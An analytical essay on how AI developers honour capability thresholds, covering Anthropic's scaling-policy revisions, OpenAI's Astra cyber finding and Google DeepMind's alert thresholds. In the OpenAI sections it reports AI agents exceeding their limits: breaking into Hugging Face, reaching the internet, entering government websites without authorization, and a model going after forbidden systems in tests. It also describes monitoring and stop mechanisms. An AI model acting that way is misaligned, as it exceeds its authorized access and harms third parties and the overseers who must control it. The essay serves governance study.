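| WHO pandemic phase 6 | Declared late, 2009 | Scale replaced, 2013 |

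Nine of the twenty triggers (45 per cent) were honoured at the first crossing, but only three (15 per cent) then stayed free of waivers and loosening for as long as they applied: the Swiss levy, the fracking limit and the bank capital steps. Neither figure is a base rate, because the rules were chosen for their instructive and well-documented histories, and a different twenty could have given almost any proportion.

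### What the counts miss

A collection like this probably overrepresents conspicuous failures, because routine execution leaves few records. Each Medicare override needed a bill, a cost estimate and a vote, and doctors' associations campaigned over every one, whereas the Swiss levy rose through an ordinance that took effect on 1 January. Quiet failures, such as undeclared crossings and unnoticed changes of method, are missed too. Leaving out routine successes makes triggers look less reliable than they are, while leaving out quiet failures has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

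Deterrence is harder still to count. Suppose 100 governments approach a debt threshold, 80 turn back because they believe the consequence will follow, and 20 cross it. If 5 of those 20 then carry out the consequence, the execution rate is 25 per cent, and the rule looks like a failure although it restrained 85 governments. Those that crossed also had the strongest reasons to resist, so a trigger that deters well may have a poor execution rate.

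Researchers can look for deterrence indirectly, in budgets and interest rates. Reuter (2015), in *National numerical fiscal rules*, studied 23 rules in 11 EU countries from 1994 to 2012 and tracked the gap between each restricted quantity and its limit, which can show a rule influencing a budget even in years when the government breaks it. Acalin and colleagues compared countries that adopted correction mechanisms with combinations of similar countries that had not. The extra interest that investors demanded from the adopters was about 0.3 percentage points lower after six months and 0.75 points lower after a year. Investors evidently expected those governments to borrow more carefully, though most of the rules had not yet had a real test.

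## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has had capability thresholds longer than any other AI developer. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, has revised it eight times since, and keeps the old versions online, so anyone can see how a threshold's wording has changed.

In the original design, each threshold led to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 added stricter protection against misuse and theft of a model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details when it knew more about such models. The old policy also contained what GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes as a commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place. As at most AI developers, the people who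 assess the models work for the company that the restrictions would burden.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed where it had not followed it to the letter. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it responded by lengthening the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. A lapse more relevant to gradual crossings involved the 2023 text's buffer, which required tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale short of a threshold. Anthropic had no technique that could predict this with confidence, so it relied on rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly as models grew. Smooth improvement makes surprises less likely, but it also leaves no clear date on which a model crosses a threshold.

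### Biological weapons

The ASL-3 safeguards against misuse are mainly meant to stop people with "relatively modest resources and expertise" from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. No number marks the point at which a model helps such people too much, so someone has to judge how much it adds to what they could do with a search engine and a textbook. Anthropic activated the safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had not concluded that the model was past this point, but it could no longer rule that out. The most visible safeguards were classifiers, separate programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones.

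Eight days earlier, Anthropic had amended a footnote about the ASL-3 security standard, which protects model weights. The standard had always excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", since almost no company could stop them. Anthropic called the revision minor and said the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard no longer required protection against a skilled engineer who decided alone to copy the weights, or an ordinary employee bribed by a foreign government.

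May 2025 was therefore a mixed case. Anthropic applied the consequence without waiting for proof of a crossing, which is about as close as anyone can come to honouring a vague threshold. But it had also loosened part of that consequence just before it was due to take effect, and the difficulty of stopping a determined insider was already known. Sweden's parliament did something similar in 2009, when it let a pension cut go ahead after changing the calculation behind it. Anthropic's amendment left most of the safeguards unchanged, including the classifiers and the defences against outside thieves.

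Anthropic also failed to apply the classifiers everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026 and that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and after finding it raised its past rating of the risk from known weapons. This was an oversight rather than a waiver, because nobody chose to set the consequence aside, but on a strict reading the trigger wasn't honoured in full, because part of the consequence was missing for eleven months.

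Acting on doubt protected Anthropic's users and the public from its models, but it did not persuade anyone else to act. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would be a public event that it could use to persuade governments and rivals to act as well. Instead its models entered the "zone of ambiguity", and Anthropic wrote that its internal uncertainty "translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry.

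The policy also had a higher biological threshold, which from March 2025 covered models that could substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Its counterpart in the 2026 versions concerns help with making novel weapons. Anthropic reworded this threshold on 26 May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". Formally, this is a redefinition. Anthropic published the old and new texts marked up against each other, which is more than most of the public bodies discussed here did when they changed a rule. However, the reason it gave could support tightening or loosening the threshold at any time. The change would be easier to judge if Anthropic had said how close it thought its models were to meeting the old wording.

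### Automating AI research

The other threshold concerns AI that does AI research. If models speed up AI development, their abilities may grow faster than people can test them or build safeguards. Anthropic has changed the wording of this threshold more than any other part of the policy.

| In force from | What would count as a crossing | What Anthropic would then owe |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, lower level | "The ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work" | A written case that identifies misalignment risks and explains how it has reduced them |
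| March 2025, upper level | "Dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | The same kind of case, with security against theft by states |
| February 2026 | AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Company plans and public reports |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, of overall capabilities and not of researchers' productivity | Company plans and public reports |
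| July 2026 | A doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect", or a model able to replace all its researchers and engineers | Company plans and public reports |

"Misalignment" means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Effective scaling is the growth of training compute, adjusted for better algorithms. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic put a number on the upper level. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so doubling the pace meant growth of $35^2 = 1{,}225$ in one year, which it rounded to a thousandfold.

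The lower level caused difficulty first. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. Anthropic had promised at the launch of its previous model, Opus 4.5, to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly stronger model. So it was already doing much of what crossing the threshold would have required, as it had with the biological weapons threshold.

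A review by METR (2026) shows how thin the evidence had become. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field, and it relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up research a great deal before it fully automated anything. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what people had learned about Opus 4.6 since its release, including from METR's own tests.

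Two weeks after admitting that it could hardly rule out that the entry-level threshold had been reached, Anthropic removed it. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, kept only the threshold based on a doubling of progress. This is the clearest redefinition in Anthropic's record, because the company had just said in public how close the line was. But most of the consequences of reaching the lower threshold remained. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its deployed models, whether or not they have reached a threshold. The Colorado River states likewise gave up their trigger but kept a cut in supply.

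The April clarification looks more innocent. Readers had pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to researchers' output, and Anthropic replied that it meant the combined capabilities of AI models. This matches the 2024 definition, which measured how fast models improved, not how fast people worked. The clarification still mattered a good deal. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12 times on average, so if the threshold had referred to researchers' output, the company would have passed it long before.

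Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, also changed the baseline for measuring progress. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic now compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose that the fastest stretch ran at 1.3 times the average for 2018 to 2024. A company moving at twice that average would have met the February wording, but under the July wording its factor would be only $2/1.3 \approx 1.5$. Comparing with the fastest stretch makes sense, because a lucky year shouldn't be mistaken for AI taking over research. But the change also raised the threshold while the indicator was approaching it.

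### Dropping the pause

Version 3.0 also replaced the promise to pause with a narrower commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old arrangement as a "binary trigger", under which Anthropic would stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. Purnell reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic adds caveat to AI safety policy in race against rivals* that Anthropic would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

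Anthropic gave several reasons, some better than others. One was that a pause by a single company may make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in The Greek Courier, 2026). An executive told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument has some force, because a pause that rivals ignored would gain little time and Anthropic might lose its influence. But Karnofsky had proposed an escape clause for this case in 2024, and Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained one. It let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without comparable protection. To use that clause, Anthropic would have had to explain publicly why its condition held, whereas removing the promise required no such claim about any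 particular rival. A company can also pause alone, as OpenAI did with some of its training in 2026.

Anthropic's argument that some requirements could not be met is stronger. It cited a report by RAND, a policy research institute, on protecting model weights from the most capable states. RAND called this level of security "currently not possible" and said a company would probably need help from the national security community. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to meet standards that nobody had yet written, and when it came to write them it found that it could not meet some of them alone. It could have hidden the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would always comply. To its credit, it changed the policy openly, before it had declared any of the higher levels reached. By contrast, the savings and loan regulator of the 1980s kept its minimum capital requirement but let insolvent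 lenders satisfy it.

Anthropic also cited the zone of ambiguity and a political climate hostile to regulation. The ambiguity was a real finding, but it is an odd argument for a weaker consequence. A company that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold could lower the threshold or pay for better tests, and either would preserve the commitment.

The last argument is that heavy consequences made Anthropic reluctant to admit a crossing. The earlier formula for when to declare one, $F/(F+D)$, shows how. An assessor who considers only harm to the company might think a needless pause ten times as bad as a missed crossing, and would then wait until the probability of a crossing reached $10/11$, or about 91 per cent. If a false alarm is only a tenth as bad as a missed crossing, 9 per cent is enough. A lighter consequence should therefore lead to earlier and more candid declarations, though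 each declaration would have less effect.

Critics care most about the loss of the pause commitment. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the pause was the only commitment that bound the company, and discusses its removal alongside a huge fundraising round and the decision to go public. Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and finds that automating AI research is now the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that it will slow down only together with the rest of the industry. On this view, the company weakened the research threshold because it intended to cross it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, which fits the new policy's division between what Anthropic will do alone and what it thinks everyone should do.

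The policy replaces the pause with public disclosure. Anthropic sets out safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, calls them "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress. Its Risk Reports must describe any gap between the company's safeguards and those it recommends to the industry, and in certain circumstances outside experts must review the reports. GovAI's assessment of the rewrite was mixed, which seems right. Outsiders can learn much more about Anthropic's models than they could in 2024, but they can no longer point to a finding that would oblige the company to stop.

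Anthropic had never had to pause under the old text, because it had the ASL-3 safeguards ready when it needed them, at what it called reasonable cost. So when it repealed the requirement to pause, no pause was due. Poland did roughly the same when it abolished its 50 per cent debt trigger, except that it had already suspended that trigger after its debt crossed the threshold.

### A factor just below two

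The remaining threshold became harder to assess within six months. In its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026 and covering the period to 15 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code in its production systems. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the company's view that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less sure of this than before because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

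METR read an unredacted copy and found it less confident than the public version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

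The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, as METR's fuller study shows. From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not ask to use the models. The public part of its analysis uses a score that combines many benchmarks. METR measured how fast this score rose before and after October 2025 and divided the later rate by the earlier one.

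| Estimate | Factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same data with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same analysis with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Judgement of most of the METR team, October 2026 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes any later speed-up look larger. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration in October to AI, which it called a subjective estimate, and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's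 staff disagreed on the share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Whether Anthropic left a crossing undeclared in the summer of 2026 depends on which part of the threshold one reads. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers at METR and Anthropic who had looked at the question leaned towards thinking that they had not. That supports Anthropic on observed progress. But the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects, and an estimate just short of a doubling, with stronger models already on the way, comes close to such an expectation.

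Ajeya Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra (2026) compared the published findings with the policy's text on 6 November and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Outsiders could not settle the question, because Anthropic controlled the evidence. Anthropic could veto publication of an earlier review of another part of the August report, though *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) records that the company removed nothing. In the study of research speed, METR could at least disclose when Anthropic had redacted something, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic cut most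 of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This argument is hard to dismiss, because when the indicator is a company's pace of research, the best evidence about it also shows others how to speed up. Publishing the evidence is therefore most dangerous for the threshold that most needs an outside assessor.

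### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic declared the crossing in the paperwork for its stock-market listing. The first version of its prospectus, on 26 October, warned investors that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until it had already happened. On 2 November Anthropic amended the text to admit that this had happened in the past, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) told investors that the company had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner compared the three versions and found that the last one also dropped a sentence stating that no current model exceeded the threshold.

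Anthropic based the determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the determination is about where the company's research is heading.

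Anthropic declared the crossing based on a forecast, which is unusual among the cases examined here. This avoided much of the lag in its benchmark data, but the public cannot check the forecast. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and it redacted forecasts that METR had seen.

Declaring the threshold crossed was easier because the policy no longer attached a pause to it. By Anthropic's own argument, this gave the company less reason to hold back. Investors can also sue a company over a misleading prospectus, which may be why the determination appeared there. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days afterwards.

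Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models under the policy, which lists measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do. Anthropic intends to record all its critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment. It aims to make its internal testing better at finding ways around the safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Risk Reports are to describe progress on these plans. The policy also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Since April the policy has also stated that the company remains free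 to pause if it sees fit. In the prospectus, Anthropic added that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that more reports would follow.

Anthropic has declared that it crossed the threshold, as its current policy requires, but it is too early to judge whether it will do the rest of what the trigger requires. Many of the planned measures were already goals in February, when the company thought it was below the threshold, so crossing it has added little that was not already due.

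The older text would have required much more. The November threshold comes from the upper level of March 2025, which required security against theft by states. Anthropic believes that no company can achieve the strongest form of this security alone, and a company that could not meet the requirement had to pause. It is uncertain whether the old threshold would have been crossed, because it measured effective compute against the average for 2018 to 2024, while METR's estimates compare benchmark scores with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. But a declaration like the one of 10 November would have raised the possibility of a pause. Anthropic removed that possibility when it redefined the consequence in February.

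The public reaction was stronger than any response the policy required. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, stated that Anthropic had activated part of its framework just before its stock market listing. It also reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, had condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

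Anthropic has one line left to cross on the same threshold, a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It wrote in November that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this. In a METR update from 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, which suggests that judging this will not get easier.

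## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's capability thresholds

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but OpenAI still had one and had to interpret it six months later. OpenAI's promise is in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy it first published in December 2023.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of ability, each with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it greatly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it could open an unprecedented one. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

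| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes one with laboratory equipment and no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
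| AI research | Gives every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model, and must protect the model's weights during development. At Critical, it must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. For all three abilities, OpenAI must also "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt can therefore end before those safeguards are in place, although the general rule still requires safeguards that work.

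That standard did not exist in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

A Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI's own leaders assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold. Reaching a preset score on an automated test suggests a crossing, but the group also weighs other evidence. It advises OpenAI's management, which makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, but only if it announces the change, judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival.

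One part of OpenAI's AI research threshold requires a new model generation to take a fifth of the time it took in a fixed baseline year, sustained for several months. OpenAI labels this part a lagging indicator. It gives the step from its model o1 to its model o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the shortened time. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have built about three more generations before this part was met. Another part, a superhuman scientist, is supposed to give earlier warning. Anthropic set its own threshold at twice the normal pace of progress, compared with OpenAI's five times. But because OpenAI's baseline year is fixed, recent fast progress does not raise its threshold.

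*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and pointed out that AI might help human hackers enormously before it automated their work. The post described the Critical threshold as extremely high and said it was unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need before judging its safeguards against misuse sufficient.

### Astra

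On the night of 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity. OpenAI was introducing isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, better protection for the weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused only those "internal activities involving Astra" that did not yet meet the new controls.

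OpenAI had already slowed down for another reason. In July, agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

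On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run and a "significant number" of other jobs involving Astra were still on hold. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

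On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also gained full control of an operating system by combining several flaws. In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

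| What the framework said in 2025 | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced an update on 18 August, when Astra had probably reached it |
| Halt development until a Critical standard is specified | Paused the Astra work that fell short of new controls, and continued the rest |
| Have sufficient safeguards during development | Required its strictest security for all Astra work, with monitoring that took roughly 20 per cent of the computing power it watched over |
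| Have sufficient safeguards before release | Judged them sufficient on 1 September, and kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers at first |

### Whether OpenAI honoured the halt

OpenAI has a good case that it followed its framework. It acted while still in doubt, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4, and said so publicly within a day. The new controls were expensive, and the company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. The framework calls for a halt only until the standard is specified, and OpenAI started to specify it on the day it announced the problem.

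But OpenAI never halted Astra's development as a whole. The instruction does not exempt work that meets controls the company is still drafting. On 18 August OpenAI said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, and by then some of Astra's training and testing was running under them. It had not published anything it called a Critical standard.

Arguably, no halt was due in August, because OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical. When it did, on 1 September, the new controls were in place and the large run had been going for four days. On this reading, OpenAI complied fully and the halt clause never required anything. The clause is flawed because the company that owes the halt can end it by writing a document, and can write that document while it is still deciding whether the halt is due.

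Under the strict test, this was a mild partial waiver. The framework required OpenAI to stop, and OpenAI stopped only the parts that looked most dangerous. This partial pause was probably easier to carry out, because OpenAI could restart its jobs one at a time as each met the new controls.

It is harder to say how much of the slowdown the trigger caused. OpenAI's post of 18 August gives both Astra and the break-in as reasons for the two-week pause, but *Path to Astra* places the pause after the break-in and attributes it to the need to harden the training systems. Neither post gives dates for the two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that earlier in the week of the Astra finding, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". So some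 of the slowdown came before the trigger. Only the measures OpenAI dated to 7 August clearly followed from the trigger: the pause on Astra work that fell short and the monitoring of all Astra's tool use.

The break-in also raises the question of whether an earlier model had crossed the Critical threshold without OpenAI declaring it. A model counts as Critical if, given only a general goal, it carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, when OpenAI had not rated any model Critical. Whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the attack was new enough are matters of judgement, so the evidence does not establish that an earlier model had crossed the threshold. Pachocki's admission is still a reason to doubt the earlier ratings.

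The High level also offered little protection against this kind of accident. It required safeguards against a misbehaving model only for large-scale use inside the company, and OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. In a later test modelled on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden systems in 56 per cent of attempts when OpenAI ran it without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. Sol also refused only 59 per cent of requests meant to trick it into giving harmful hacking help, compared with 91.5 per cent for Astra, though OpenAI had other filters meant to catch what the model let through. OpenAI had released Sol as a High model, which gives some idea of how much risk the "sufficiently minimize" standard allowed.

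### The pause that no threshold required

OpenAI stopped again less than three weeks after clearing Astra for release. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the company had disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorization. On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behaviour.

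The September pause was broader than the one in August, but no trigger in the Preparedness Framework called for it. It was a discretionary decision, like the English moratorium on fracking, and so falls outside the four outcomes. Nobody could have held OpenAI to this pause or to any terms for ending it, though a company willing to stop without being obliged to is arguably more reassuring than one that merely follows its own text. OpenAI had said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the decision to its own judgement.

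The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to a case of the company following a trigger, since the framework forbids releasing a High or Critical model with insufficient safeguards. However, Jain did not mention a threshold in the statement, so the company may have applied some other standard.

### The framework OpenAI has not replaced

OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In September, it still judged Astra against the 2025 thresholds. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its *Frontier Governance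 Framework*, from May 2026, covers the company's legal duties and did not replace the Preparedness Framework.

In the meantime OpenAI has changed its practice. On 18 November it described new rules for research, staff use and public release. It had already introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI jobs, which its *Safety* page lists under 9 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. A separate mechanism halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

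The automatic stop is triggered without a committee first weighing the evidence. It is much easier to apply than the Critical threshold because a model has either reached the internet or it hasn't. It can still fail if the monitor misses the connection, and it takes effect only after something has gone wrong, whereas a capability threshold is meant to bring in safeguards beforehand.

OpenAI has not yet redefined its thresholds, and the old text still stands. There is reason to expect an honest revision. The 2025 framework put most of its requirements at the point of release, and the Hugging Face break-in has since shown that a model can do damage long before then. Every change OpenAI has made since July has also tightened its controls. But the timing is suspicious, because the company announced the rewrite 11 days after it found that a model might have reached the one threshold that required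 a halt. If the new framework leaves out the halt, OpenAI will have removed it just after it became inconvenient, as Poland did with its debt trigger. By 30 November the company was also proposing shared safety standards for the industry, in *People must remain in control of the future*.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds its policy around "critical capability levels". Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines them as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route, without any safeguards. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Google sets an alert threshold below each level so that it is warned before a model becomes dangerous.

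The water authority could do the same by ordering its engineers to report whenever the lake fell below 303 metres, well before the cut fell due at 300. The gap has to be wide enough to cover whatever happens before the next reading. If a model's score on some test rises by $g$ points a month, Google tests every $T$ months, and the test may be wrong by $e$ points, the alert should sit at least

$$gT + e$$

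points below the critical level. Suppose that scores rise by 3 points a month, tests are four months apart and the error is 5 points. The gap must then be 17 points. If progress speeds up to 5 points a month, it must be 25, or the tests must come more often. Google's framework allows for both remedies when the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate.

An alert obliges Google to assess how close the model is to the critical level and to draw up a response plan. The plan usually includes safeguards, but if the model is far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, the plan "may include updating the alert threshold".

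Two Gemini models reached alert thresholds in 2025, according to the reports Google published with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the threshold for cyberattacks, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google added protections as a precaution. Google did not conclude that either model had reached the critical level.

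By its own account, Google did what both alerts required. This was not very demanding, since an alert requires only an assessment and a plan, much as a missed sector limit in Germany required only a programme. Unlike the German transport ministry, Google seems to have acted on its plans. A critic would add that the alerts test whether Google will investigate, and are little evidence of whether it would hold a model back.

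Google's framework lets it move an alert after a model has set it off, which seems to encourage Google to redefine alerts. Moving an alert can be justified, because one that goes off for harmless models is badly placed. The framework also lets Google adjust alerts when progress is faster than expected, which would normally mean setting them earlier. But the framework does not state where any alert is set, so an outsider could not check whether Google had moved one, or in which direction.

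### What follows at a critical level

Google's policy is less strict than OpenAI's once a model reaches a critical level. Before a public release, an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable based on a safety case. Google can continue developing the model as long as it considers the weights secure enough. METR had counted Google DeepMind among the eight companies whose policies contained conditions for halting development, and security is the condition that remains in the current version.

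The framework recommends a level of security for each critical level, but Google may decide that a lower one is adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. OpenAI's escape clause is stricter, since OpenAI must announce any reduction and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google only has to match other companies and doesn't have to announce a reduction. Google explains that some protections do society little good unless every leading developer adopts them. Securing model weights is one example, since a thief could steal a less careful rival's weights instead. The security Google applies when a model reaches a critical level therefore depends partly on how careless its competitors are.

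### The revision of April 2026

Google has revised its framework three times. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates the versions to May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and 17 April 2026. The latest, version 3.1, adds "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One of them covers a model that might help people with modest resources carry out a smaller attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This change tightens the policy, because Google must now assess and reduce risks at a point where the old framework had no specific requirement. It is one of the few revisions in this history that tightened a policy without an accident prompting it.

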